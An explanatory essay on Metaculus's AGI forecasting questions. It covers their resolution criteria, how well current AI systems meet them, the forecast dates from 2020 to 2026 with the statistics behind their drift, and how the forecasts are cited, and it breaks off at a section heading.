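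Metaculus retired the second aggregate in November 2024, and it now appears only in a tool for comparing aggregation methods. The reason may be that a complicated formula is harder to justify when a weighted median does almost as well, but this is a guess. The change made little difference for the AGI dates. *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023), a study of exchange-rate forecasts, notes that the site usually hid the Metaculus Prediction while a question was open. Readers normally saw the community forecast, which gives a user with years of excellent scores no more weight than a newcomer who forecast a minute later.

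## What the AGI questions actually ask

A community forecast for AGI predicts when certain written conditions will be met, so its meaning depends on those conditions. People disagree about whether AGI must match a typical adult or a leading expert, and whether it needs physical skills or only intellectual ones. If a question only asked when AGI would arrive, forecasters would have to guess which definition the administrators intended.

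Anyone can check the tests in Metaculus's AGI questions, but a machine might pass them without being what most people mean by AGI, or fail them even though it is. Metaculus makes the same compromise in its FAQ, where it rejects "When will the United States collapse?" as ambiguous and suggests asking for the country's 2050 score in the *Freedom in the World* report. Anyone could look up that score, but it doesn't measure collapse, since a country could keep a good score while its economy fell apart.

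### The weak AGI question

A user called Anthony (2020), presumably Aguirre, opened *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* on 18 January 2020. The question can stay open until 2200. Its original title was *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, without the word "weakly".

The background text complained about the spread of expert opinion. In one survey it cited, half of AI researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040, while a fifth thought the odds would not be even until 2100 or later. The author wanted a definition tied to established benchmarks, and chose four tasks that he thought a typical college-educated person could easily complete. A single system must be able to:

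- **Pass a Turing test** reliably, of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal. In a Turing test, a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.
- **Resolve Winograd schemas** with at least 90% accuracy, on a robust set such as Winogrande. These are sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader must work out what "it" refers to.
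- **Do SAT mathematics** as well as a student at the 75th percentile, on a full section from about 2015 to 2020, using only images of the pages. The SAT is an American university entrance exam, and in 2016 this took a score of 600 out of 800.
- **Learn Montezuma's Revenge**, an Atari game from 1984, from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

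The author also required the system to be "unified". For example, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe its progress while playing the game. This rules out a bundle of specialised programs presented as one system. The original text also required that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Later wording omits that limit, which outsiders could hardly have checked.

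A system meets the criteria if someone demonstrates it or if its developers confidently and credibly state that it has the required abilities. The question then resolves to the date when the public first learned of the system and its abilities, even if the judgement comes later.

This backdating may explain why the community forecast gave some probability to dates that had already passed. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus showed the question still unresolved, with about 1,800 forecasters, and the community gave a 25% chance to dates before 23 September 2026. Some of that probability probably comes from people who hadn't updated their forecasts, but it also makes sense for someone who thinks a system already announced will turn out to qualify.

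### The general AI question and its neighbours

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on 23 August 2020 and sets harder tests. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which preserves the wording of March 2026, lists tasks that "at least some humans" can complete, whereas the weak question names a typical college-educated person. One system must:

- **Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test** in which participants can exchange text, images and audio. The judges try to unmask the machine with difficult questions that favour the humans.
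- **Assemble a model car** from human-readable instructions, using suitable robotic hardware. The example is a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent.
- **Answer 90% of questions correctly**, on average across all subjects, in a dataset by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. This is the test usually called MMLU, with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects such as law, medicine and physics.
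- **Solve programming problems** at the first attempt, with at least 90% accuracy on the interview-level problems in a collection called APPS.

A single demonstration is enough to meet the Turing test and model car criteria. Some of the criteria must be newer than the question, because Hendrycks and colleagues released their dataset in September 2020 and APPS in 2021. The earliest forecasters therefore answered a somewhat different question from the one now on the site.

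An older question asks whether human-machine intelligence parity will arrive before 2040. Three interviewers set the same two-hour exam for a machine and three graduate students in physics, mathematics and computer science. They choose questions that favour the students, and someone with no stake in the result marks the answers blind. The machine must outscore at least two of the three students. It doesn't have to pass for human, so it benefits from knowing more than a person could. The weak AGI question's background text describes its bar as "arguably somewhat lower". About 2,700 people have forecast on the parity question, and a listing beside *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) gives a 96% chance of parity before 2040.

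Barnett's own question concerns a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether a computer will pass a demanding Turing test by 2029. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) concerns a similar test but no bet. An AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants, all of whom are trying to stop it from passing.

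Another question is how many months will separate weak AGI from the first superintelligent AI, one that can do any task at least as well as the best humans in that field or can design machines that do. In October 2026 the median answer was 28.1 months, and the middle half of answers ranged from 8.45 to 117 months. The median had been 32.8 months a year earlier, and in February 2025 Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* listed 42.2 months. It also listed 19.7 months for the gap between weak AGI and a superintelligent "oracle".

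These answers don't fit together very well. Adding 28.1 months to the median date for weak AGI puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI, though a superintelligence by that definition could surely assemble a model car. Medians don't add exactly, and because these distributions have long right tails, the median of the sum tends to be later than the sum of the medians. Also, only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, against about 1,900 for general AI. Even so, the two figures conflict if they are quoted as the considered view of one crowd.

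### How today's systems measure up

Some observers think the weak AGI question is nearly settled. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports a tally that the business professor Ethan Mollick shared in March, citing Stefan Schubert. According to the tally, GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT, leaving only the Atari game. The tally is generous, and it combines results from three models, although the question requires a single model to meet all the criteria.

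The mathematics criterion is the easiest to accept as met. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 700 on SAT mathematics in 2023, although it did not give the model the whole exam as page images. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school-age mathematicians, several AI systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42, according to *Hurtling through 2026*. The College Board has replaced the paper SAT with a digital one, but old papers still exist, and a current model that can read images would almost certainly pass them.

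The claim about Winograd schemas has less support than it appears to. OpenAI reported Winogrande scores of about 78% for GPT-3 and 87.5% for GPT-4, both below the required 90%. Specialised models passed 90% earlier, but the "unified" clause excludes programs trained for one dataset. A leading model of late 2026 would very probably pass, though developers now seldom report results on the test. The test questions have also been public for years, so a high score could partly reflect memorisation.

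Nobody appears to have run the Atari test under the stated rules. A hundred hours at 60 frames a second comes to 21.6 million frames, while the specialised programs that first explored the whole level needed billions. A language model has a different advantage, because it has probably read walkthroughs of the game. The criteria limit the hours of play but don't specify whether that reading counts as learning. They also don't specify whether a model that writes and trains a separate program to play for it would form a single system with that program.

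At least one trader anticipated this. In Manifold's play-money market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the trader bet No because of the game and the unified-system requirement.

That leaves the Turing test, where the dispute is about what the criterion means.

### Five minutes or two hours

The Loebner Prize no longer exists. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* reconstructs its format from archived pages. In the finals, four judges each held four rounds of text conversation, questioning one program and one human for 25 minutes in each round. To win silver, a program had to fool half the judges. The last contest, in 2019, used a very different format without judges.

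The contest's end doesn't resolve the weak AGI question, because that question only requires a test of the same type. The end did affect Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), which depended on the medal itself. Administrators resolved that question as Ambiguous about a month after it opened, when it had only five forecasters.

A medal would also have been a noisy measure. A program so humanlike that every judge had to guess would still have a 5/16 (31%) chance of fooling fewer than two of the four judges and missing silver. A program that fooled each judge only 30% of the time would win silver about 35% of the time. The word "reliably" in the criterion is therefore important, but the criterion gives no required number of wins.

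The best-known recent experiment is much shorter. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had participants hold two text conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with a machine, and then choose the human. Participants chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers instructed it to adopt a humanlike persona. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1, given the same instructions, 56% of the time. They also chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, which suggests that some participants were easy to fool.

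Whether this counts as passing depends on the standard. A commenter on *Large language models pass the Turing test* pointed out that Alan Turing wrote of "five minutes of questioning", so his prediction had come true about 25 years late. A trader on Manifold's *AGI When?* objected that the market's criteria require at least two hours, but took the result as strong evidence that AI could pass the full test already or very soon. Rapaport (2026) writes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that some people who agree that language models have passed infer that the models show signs of thinking, while others deny that they are intelligent at all.

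Metaculus' administrators have adopted the stricter reading, that the criterion requires an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because judges in past Loebner contests had asked Winograd schema questions. Jones and Bergen's experiment doesn't meet that standard.

The extra time may matter a great deal. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being detected in each five-minute stretch, independently of the others. It would go undetected for five minutes 90% of the time, for 25 minutes 59% of the time and for two hours only 8% of the time. The real chances are unlikely to be constant or independent, but a judge who finds a weak point can keep returning to it. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* emphasizes this advantage and considers the Turing test the hardest of the four weak AGI criteria because of it.

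In a Turing test, a machine's intelligence can give it away. Steve Worswick, who created the 2018 bronze medallist Mitsuku, observed that a program that gives the exact population of Norway doesn't seem very human. Answering "no idea" is more convincing but less useful. A judge could also expose a commercial model by asking for something it refuses to write. Developers could train a model to feign ignorance and refuse less, but they have little commercial reason to. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* calls the Turing test "defunct" and argues for a new way to test AI.

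### The slowest criterion sets the date

A question that requires four abilities resolves only when a system has the last of them. If *T*₁ to *T*₄ are the dates when AI first masters each task, the resolution date *T* can't be earlier than the latest of them:

*T* ≥ max(*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *T*₄).

The question can't resolve before AI can do the hardest task, and it may resolve later, since one system has to do every task and someone has to show or credibly state that it can. The chance that the question resolves by a given date therefore can't exceed the chance for the hardest task. If four tasks each had an 80% chance and were independent, the chance of all four would be 41%. But a better model tends to improve at several tasks at once, so the true figure would lie between 41% and 80%, before allowing for any delay in testing.

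A single criterion can greatly affect forecasts on the general AI question. Leading models had passed 90% on the Hendrycks dataset by the end of 2024, and programming is one of their strengths, but the model car criterion requires a robot. If a forecaster's median date is 2028 for the three criteria that need no robot and 2033 for the car, their median for the whole question can be no earlier than 2033, however quickly AI takes over office work. Two forecasters who agree about everything that happens on a computer may therefore give dates years apart because they disagree about how soon capable robots will arrive.

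Robotics research has started to use the same models. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several language models control of simulated walking robots, a robotic arm and a real four-legged robot, using anything from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions. They wanted to know whether the models' strengths carry over to a field that combines logic with precise 3D understanding. Assembling a detailed scale model would also require a robot to handle small parts through a long sequence of steps, where an early mistake can spoil the result.

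### Tests without jobs, jobs without tests

A system could meet all four weak AGI criteria and still be unable to do most jobs. The longest test is the hundred hours of game play, and none involves running a project for months, learning an employer's habits or dealing with an angry customer. The general AI question adds a physical task and professional knowledge, but it doesn't test sustained work either.

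Some people think even the general question is too easy to satisfy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the possibility that a rigid model, unable to create truly new capabilities for itself, would qualify. Traders put the chance that it is too weak at 76%, but there are only about seven of them, so the figure means little. The market will resolve according to whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system that satisfies the Metaculus question AGI, which is the kind of judgement that Metaculus tries to avoid.

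Forecasts on Metaculus' other questions also suggest that the date of AGI is a poor guide to its effect on work. On one question, 28 forecasters estimated what share of the US population would have jobs five years after AGI. The share is roughly 60% today. Their median was 39.7%, with a middle half from 17.7% to 55.6%, a range that extends from most workers losing their jobs to most keeping them.

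The opposite failure now seems at least as likely. *AI #196*, a newsletter by thezvi from late November 2026, reported that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. A month before that newsletter, the weak AGI question, which requires a good score in school mathematics, was still open. A system could transform research or office work without anyone running the Atari test, and its developers would gain little from formally stating that it could pass.

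A reader of *On the Loebner Silver Prize* made a related point in 2023. The author could hardly imagine a system winning silver by July 2024, so the reader suggested imagining the full automation of AI research instead, since that would matter more and would soon produce a silver medallist anyway. The author doubted that automation would come first, but agreed that an automated researcher would not need to pretend to be human. If the reader is right about the order, the question would resolve only after AI research had been fully automated, too late to give the advance warning that most people hoped to get from it.

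The best defence of these criteria is that the alternatives also have serious problems. Forecasts can be scored only if someone can eventually determine what happened. In the Manifold market on weak AGI by 2025, one user refused to bet because the outcome depended on agreement among "industry experts", whom the user considered biased. Questions about companies' claims are easier to check. Administrators resolved as No a question on whether OpenAI would call GPT-5 AGI within 30 days of its release. But a company chooses its words for commercial and legal reasons, so such a question measures its public relations as much as its technology.

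Fixed wording also helps readers compare forecasts. If the criteria stay the same, a change in the forecast date reflects a change in expectations or in who is forecasting, not a new definition of AGI. Other sites can also use the same criteria. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies them and is set to resolve by them. The wording has changed at times, which makes forecasts from the early years harder to compare.

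Readers can also use several questions together to bracket a concept that none of them captures. Someone who thinks AGI lies between the weak and general definitions can take the two dates as rough limits, provided their idea of AGI involves abilities similar to the ones tested. The two dates don't bracket economic change, which could come before either question resolves or long after both. Questions about employment or economic growth address that more directly, though few people have answered the ones on the site.

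The four weak criteria probably made more sense together in 2020, when separate programs handled language and video games and it was reasonable to expect that a single system able to do both could do a lot else. Language models then became extremely good at some of the tasks without needing to be taught the others. The criteria can still be checked, but passing them is now weaker evidence of general ability than their author could have expected.

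### When the wording fails

One way administrators can deal with a question whose wording no longer fits events is to clarify it while it is open. Metaculus considers this most appropriate soon after a question opens, when the criteria conflict, or when the clarification adds detail without changing the meaning much. A larger change would be unfair to people who had forecast under the old wording. Reading the Loebner criterion as an adversarial test adds detail, but it also makes the test harder than the casual five-minute chat some forecasters may have had in mind.

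If a source disappears, administrators try to find a functional equivalent unless the question includes different instructions. They could accept a new contest in place of the Loebner Prize, or another set of schemas in place of Winogrande. They can also correct a resolution that later turns out to be wrong.

Metaculus began annulling questions only in April 2023. Before then, it resolved questions as Ambiguous both when the facts were unclear and when a question's assumptions had failed. Administrators would probably annul the 2021 question about the Loebner medal today, since nobody doubted that the contest had stopped. Metaculus did annul *When will an AI program be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts?* Its 185 forecasters received no score, although the question was obviously relevant to AI's later performance in the site's own tournaments.

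Annulment could distort forecasts of AGI because Metaculus scores only the questions it doesn't annul. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving before 2030. Suppose also that administrators annul the question in half of those early cases, because the world is changing so fast, and resolve it normally in every later case. Early arrivals then make up 25 of every 75 scored outcomes, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by entering 33% rather than 50%. Proper scoring rules don't remove this incentive, though there is no evidence that people forecast this way, and administrators may never annul the AGI questions.

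For questions that might rank in the top 1% by impact, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, a person or group authorized to choose the resolution that fits best. *Long list of AI questions* asks for a council's best estimate of the computing power used in the largest AI training run, a figure that companies may keep secret. A council can also handle cases that the question's author didn't foresee, such as a model that trains another program to play the Atari game. But forecasters then have to predict the council's judgement as well as the event.

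Complaints about wording persist. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, accuses prediction markets and Metaculus of "gaming resolution criteria" at their users' expense. The original weak AGI question already provided for disputes about whether a system qualified. Its author and two AI experts of his choice would decide by majority vote.

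## How the forecast dates have moved

In early 2020 the community's median date for weak AGI was around 2051. It fell sharply in 2020, climbed back into the 2040s, and fell again between April 2022 and March 2023. Since then it has moved in both directions, and on 26 October 2026 it was 3 September 2027, about two years later than the March 2023 median. The general AI date stayed close to its 2023 level for most of 2025 and 2026, then moved about two years earlier between July and October 2026.

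### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

When the weak AGI date stood at January 2026, The Decoder reported that this was about 25 years earlier than the forecast of early 2020, which implies that the first forecasts were near 2051. The date had dropped to 2033 before the end of 2020, according to *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), a post in a regular series on forecasting. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 came out in the middle of that year, but the timing is the only evidence linking it to the drop. The question was also new, and a few new forecasters can move the median on a new question a long way.

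The date then drifted back up and spent about a year in the 2040s. In the week before 18 April 2022 it dropped to 2033 again. *Mantic Monday* linked this drop to news of DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions; PaLM, a large language model from Google; and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model whose results suggested developers had been training their systems inefficiently. The blog post *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022) recorded the date as November 2032 at about two in the afternoon on 19 April, and as 14 June 2032 less than three hours later. This five-month shift was probably due more to which forecasters happened to log in than to developments in AI.

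By 19 June the forecast date had reached 9 January 2029. In May, DeepMind had announced Gato, a single network that could hold a conversation and play Atari games. One forecaster moved from 2034 to 2026 because of Gato, explaining that the main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to combine language and games in a single system. One person's account can't explain why the crowd's forecast moved three years, but the reason closely fits the question's wording.

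New forecasters could also have moved the date. The weak AGI question went from 284 forecasters to 354 within a month that spring. On 20 April, a commenter on *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* gave the general AI median as 2045 and warned readers to allow for the inflow. If the newcomers expected AGI sooner than existing forecasters did, they would have lowered the median even if nobody had changed their prediction. The general AI date also varied widely that year, from June 2036 at one point in July to July 2043 in September.

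Metaculus forecasters didn't foresee how early a date the site's top forecasters would come to give for AGI. In July 2020 Metaculus (2020) asked what date that group would give on 1 July 2022. When forecasting closed on 26 April 2022, after the April drop, the median answer was May 2035 and the middle half ran from May 2031 to October 2040. The question resolved as June 2030.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Nine days later the weak AGI date was 30 October 2027, some 17 months earlier than in July. The blogger who recorded it doubted that ChatGPT had moved it much, but this can't be checked without a figure from late November. GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023. Ten days after that, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Chris_Leong, 2023) reported weak AGI as a little over two years away and general AI as about ten. The weak AGI date had moved roughly another two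 years earlier since December. The cause may have been GPT-4, or the months that millions of people had spent trying out ChatGPT. One commenter on the post favoured the second explanation, arguing that news about AI had sounded like hype until outsiders could test the models themselves.

It is uncertain whether the forecast dates started falling before or after the AI releases of 2022. In a comment on the same post, the writer Gwern said that a plot of the general AI forecasts seemed to show the dates rising throughout 2021 and starting to fall around December. If so, Chinchilla, PaLM, Gato and DALL-E 2 came too late to have started the fall. Another commenter thought the forecasts were too noisy to date the turning point to a particular month.

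### The dates since 2020

The table gives the median dates, with the range covering the middle half of the probability in brackets where it is known. Anthony, in the last column, is the user who opened the weak AGI question.

| Date of forecast | Weak AGI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2051 | not yet open | The Decoder |
| Later in 2020 | 2033 | | *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* |
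| Year to April 2022 | 2040s | | *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* |
| 20 Apr 2022 | Feb 2032 | 2045 (2032–2067) | *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]*; *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* |
| 19 Jun 2022 | Jan 2029 | | *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* |
| 9 Dec 2022 | Oct 2027 | | *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* |
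| 24 Mar 2023 | about mid-2025 | about 2033 | Chris_Leong |
| Probably 2024 | Oct 2027 (Dec 2025–Mar 2032) | Jul 2032 | Anthony |
| 21 Dec 2024 | Dec 2026 (Sep 2025–Oct 2029) | | Metaculus |
| Before Feb 2025 | | Nov 2031 (Jun 2027–Apr 2042) | Metaculus |
| 22 Feb 2025 | | Apr 2030 (Oct 2026–Apr 2038) | Metaculus |
| Jun 2025 | Feb 2027 | Jul 2033 | Metaculus |
| 18 Jul 2025 | May 2027 (Dec 2025–May 2030) | | Anthony |
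| Aug 2025 | Apr 2027 (Jan 2026–Jun 2030) | Jul 2032 (Nov 2027–Dec 2041) | Anthony; Metaculus |
| 30 Oct 2025 | Oct 2027 | Jun 2033 (Oct 2028–Jun 2045) | Anthony |
| 20 Jun 2026 | Jun 2028 (Nov 2026–Mar 2032) | Feb 2033 (Mar 2029–Jun 2041) | Metaculus |
| 26 Jul 2026 | Aug 2028 | Oct 2032 | Metaculus |
| 26 Oct 2026 | Sep 2027 (Sep 2026–Nov 2029) | Nov 2030 (Mar 2028–Oct 2036) | Metaculus |

Two of the rows have only rough dates, estimated from the number of forecasters. The weak AGI question had 1,554 forecasters on 21 December 2024, so a forecast with 1,523 is older. A similar forecast with 1,516 forecasters, which gave 12 November 2027 for Anthony's question, must also predate December 2024.

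The spread has changed as much as the median. In April 2022 the middle half of the general AI forecast covered 35 years. It covered about 11 years in February 2025, nearly 17 that October, and eight and a half in October 2026.

### Was AGI ever fifty years away?

People often overstate how far the forecasts have fallen. TechBullion puts the community's 2020 median at "roughly 50 years out", or around 2070, but offers no data. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026) also describes a shift from 50 years to five on both questions.

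The surviving figures don't support a starting point of 50 years. The weak AGI date was about 31 years away in early 2020 and about 13 years away later that year. For general AI, a commenter on Chris_Leong's post fitted a straight line to the forecasts up to spring 2023. Extended back to the question's opening in August 2020, the line gives about 2054, or 33 years away. That is probably too late, because the dates rose during 2021 and then fell, and a straight line fitted to such a pattern tends to be too high at both ends. Either question may have shown a date near 2070 for a few days after it opened, but that would be a poor baseline because hardly anyone had forecast yet.

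The comparison's end point is also selective. In February 2025, the median forecast for general AI was April 2030, five years away. By August, the median was seven years away. A fall from about thirty years to between four and seven is still very large.

### Why the date recedes when nothing happens

Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already arrived. The median arrival date is then 6.6 years away, because 0.9 to the power 6.6 is about one half. If a year passes without AGI, the median is still 6.6 years away, so the forecast date is now a year later even though nobody has become more pessimistic.

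The median forecast date for weak AGI was a little over two years away in March 2023, and two years and three days away on 20 June 2026. If the chance of arrival is constant, a two-year median corresponds to 29% a year, which leaves a probability of about a third that weak AGI would still not have arrived after the three and a quarter years between those forecasts. Its failure to arrive in 2025 is therefore only weak evidence that the 2023 forecast was unreasonable.

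In practice the median should move later by more than a year each year, because forecasters don't know the yearly chance of AGI, and each year without it is a reason to think that chance is low. The August 2025 forecast fits this uncertainty, since the date by which the probability reached 75% was almost three times as far away as the median. With a constant yearly chance, it would have been exactly twice as far away.

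Between August 2025 and July 2026, the community's median date slipped by 16 months, to August 2028. By a rough calculation, the passage of time alone could have moved it by about two years. In August 2025 the community gave about 36% to dates before 26 July 2026, assuming an even spread between the 25% point and the median. If no system had qualified by then, forecasters should have removed that 36% and scaled up the rest. The new median would then be the old forecast's 68% point, which lies in the first half of 2029 or shortly after.

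The question's backdating rule weakens this result because it gives users a reason to leave some probability on past dates. Still, the forecast date could have slipped without users losing any confidence in AI.

### A slipping date and rising capabilities

It remains unclear why AI progress didn't bring the weak AGI date forward by more. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public all underestimated progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Yet the weak AGI date moved later for most of that period.

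Between October 2025 and July 2026, the weak AGI date moved ten months later while the general AI date moved eight months earlier. The cause is more likely to be something specific to the weak AGI question than general doubt about AI. Such doubt should have pushed the general AI date later too, since that question has harder tests.

The question's wording and untried tests are the most likely reasons its date has moved later. A forecaster who thinks current models could already pass must still guess when someone will run a strict Turing test and a hundred hours of Montezuma's Revenge, or when a developer will credibly state that its model could do both. A better model hardly changes that guess. If the chance of someone settling the question is about the same every month, the forecast date moves a month later with each month that passes. The administrators' strict reading of the Turing test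 criterion would add to the delay. This is an inference, since nobody has surveyed the forecasters, but it accounts for the two dates moving in opposite directions.

Real doubt may have played a larger part in early 2025. The general AI date moved from April 2030 in February to July 2033 in June, while the weak AGI date moved only about two months later between December and June. The robotics criterion or an influx of new forecasters could explain the difference. The general AI question gained 242 forecasters between 22 February and 9 August. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so if all 242 had been the last to forecast, they would have carried about 95% of the weight in August. Returning users must have reduced that share, but the newcomers alone could have moved the date by years.

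Between July and October 2026, both forecast dates moved earlier, by nearly a year for weak AGI and almost two years for general AI. The two shifts seem likely to share a cause. AI systems earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad that summer, and one won the Metaculus Cup in September, but only the timing links these results to the shifts.

Metaculus invites users to vote on the "key factors" behind a forecast, which might have answered such questions. In October 2025, a Chinese war over Taiwan had the most votes on the weak AGI question. An AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna was second with 22 votes, and a factor about reliable AI agents had one.

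### A test for slow updating

The median forecast date can drift predictably even when every forecaster is rational. Many readers conclude from its long fall that the crowd was too slow and that anyone could have predicted the next drop, but the probability of AGI by a fixed date helps test this better than the median does.

A rational forecaster's probability has no predictable drift. A forecaster who expects, on average, to be more confident next month already has reason to be more confident today. This holds even while the median forecast date moves later. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year and four years remain before the end of 2030. The probability of AGI by then is 34.4%. After a year without AGI it falls to 27.1%, and if AGI arrives it rises to 100%. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by their chances, is 0.9 × 27.1% + 0.1 × 100%, which is again 34.4%.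 People see only the falls while the question is open, because the arrival of AGI would resolve it.

There is also a rule for how much a rational forecast should move. Call today's probability *p*₀ and next year's *p*₁. The quantity *p*(1 − *p*) measures uncertainty, and is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Since the average of *p*₁ is *p*₀,

E[(*p*₁ − *p*₀)²] = *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) − E[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)].

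In words, the expected squared movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

For example, a forecaster might give AGI by 2030 a 40% chance while waiting for the results of an experiment. Good results would raise the forecast to 60%, bad results would lower it to 20%, and the two are equally likely. The squared movement is 0.2² = 0.04 in both cases. Uncertainty starts at 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and ends at 0.24 after good results or 0.16 after bad ones, an average of 0.20. The expected fall in uncertainty is also 0.04, as the rule requires.

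A slow forecaster might respond to the same results in four steps of five points each. The forecast ends at the same point, but the squared movements add up to only 4 × 0.05², or 0.01. Too little squared movement relative to the fall in uncertainty indicates slow updating, and after the first step anyone could predict the other three. An excitable forecaster who goes from 40% to 60% and back for no good reason has a squared movement of 0.08 and no fall in uncertainty.

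A single question can't show which kind of forecaster the crowd is, because several pieces of news in a row sometimes point the same way. In April 2022 the community gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2032, and by October 2026 the figure was roughly 60%. A rational forecaster at 25% has at most a 25/60 chance, or about 42%, of ever reaching 60%. If forecasters reached 60% more often than that, and were right in 60% of those cases, general AI would arrive by 2032 more than 25% of the time. The median moved by about 14 years, but the underlying change in probability was not extraordinary.

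The forecast date for general AI may have moved earlier in one large step rather than steadily. The straight line fitted to the forecasts had the date moving 5.5 years earlier per year, so that it would match the current date on 9 October 2025. Using only the forecasts from 2022 onwards, the same commenter got a rate of 16 years per year and AGI on 31 October 2023. Both dates passed without AGI. Another commenter saw one steep update in early 2022 with little change afterwards. The later figures fit that better, since the forecast date was about 2033 in March 2023 and February 2033 in June 2026. A single large step would be expected if forecasters react quickly to important news.

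Looking at many questions together could give better evidence of whether the crowd is slow to update. If it is, a rise in one month should tend to be followed by another the next, and total movement should be smaller than the total drop in uncertainty. Hobbhahn (2022), in *How good were our AI timeline predictions so far?*, compared the first and last forecasts on a set of Metaculus questions about AI and found no significant shift in the community's expectations. However, his essay appeared about a week before the sharp drop in forecast dates in April 2022.

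A later analysis, using forecasts up to March 2023, applied the movement rule to the second half of each question's life. Across 199 AI questions, squared movement averaged 0.0219 and the fall in uncertainty averaged 0.0144. The excess movement suggests that the crowd updated too much rather than too slowly. However, the analysis tested each question separately and averaged the results, so it made little use of the number of questions, and it couldn't rule out rational updating.

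Todd's finding that nearly every group of forecasters underestimated the pace of progress suggests the opposite. But those forecasts all covered the same 18 months and the same few companies, so one run of unexpectedly good models could have made all of them wrong. Two hundred questions about AI therefore provide far less independent evidence than two hundred about unrelated subjects. A fair test would have to cover several periods, including some in which AI progressed more slowly than expected.

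## How the forecasts came to be cited as evidence

Many people know the Metaculus dates only from articles and reports that quote them. *Less Noise, More Truth*, Metaculus's account of its methods, lists the arrival of AGI among the site's most-cited questions. Writers have used the dates to show that opinion has shifted, to supply a number for a calculation, to choose between experts who disagree, and to argue that people should hurry. A forecast has to be much better to justify planning a career around AGI arriving in 2031 than to show that people expect AGI sooner than they used to.

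### A number anyone can look up

Astral Codex Ten recalled in November 2026 that, until recently, someone who wanted a forecast as good as the best humans could make had few options. They could hire a team of superforecasters, which cost thousands of dollars and took weeks, or hope that a prediction market or Metaculus already had a suitable question. Metaculus had one on AGI, and its forecast was free, came with a graph going back to 2020, and used a published method.

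The Metaculus forecast was also always current. The best-known survey of AI researchers, by Katja Grace and colleagues, last collected answers in 2023, and people were still quoting them in 2026. In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues list speed as a strength of forecasting platforms, which react to news faster than annual surveys.

A forecast quoted elsewhere goes out of date when the original changes. In March 2025 the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours published *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of what different groups expect. It gave the Metaculus forecast as a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and 50% by 2031, as of December 2024. The page still carried those figures in January 2026, although the median had moved to June 2033 by October 2025. 80,000 Hours had dated the figures, so readers could see how old they were.

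### Showing that opinion has moved

The economist Max Roser wrote an overview of AI timelines for Our World in Data, a website that explains global problems with charts. The World Economic Forum reprinted it in February 2023. In *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years*, Roser (2023) reported that, as of November 2022, Metaculus forecasters gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2040. He added that they had shortened their timeline by about a decade in spring 2022, when several AI breakthroughs came sooner than many people had expected.

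The least demanding use of the forecast is to cite how it has changed. Even if 2040 turns out to be badly wrong, a large change in the answer to one question is a sign that expectations have changed, or at least that people with different expectations have started to forecast.

Sarma and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion. Surveys, crowd forecasts and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they argue that this agreement between independent methods strengthens the signal. How much it does so depends on how independent the methods are. If three estimates have errors with the same variance σ², and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average of the three has an error variance of

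σ²(1 + 2ρ)/3.

Averaging three uncorrelated estimates cuts the variance to a third of a single estimate's. If the correlation between them is 0.8, the variance only falls to 87%, so the second and third estimates add very little. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but it is probably high, because Metaculus users can read the surveys and the models before they forecast, and everyone involved saw the same AI systems come out.

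### Putting a date into a calculation

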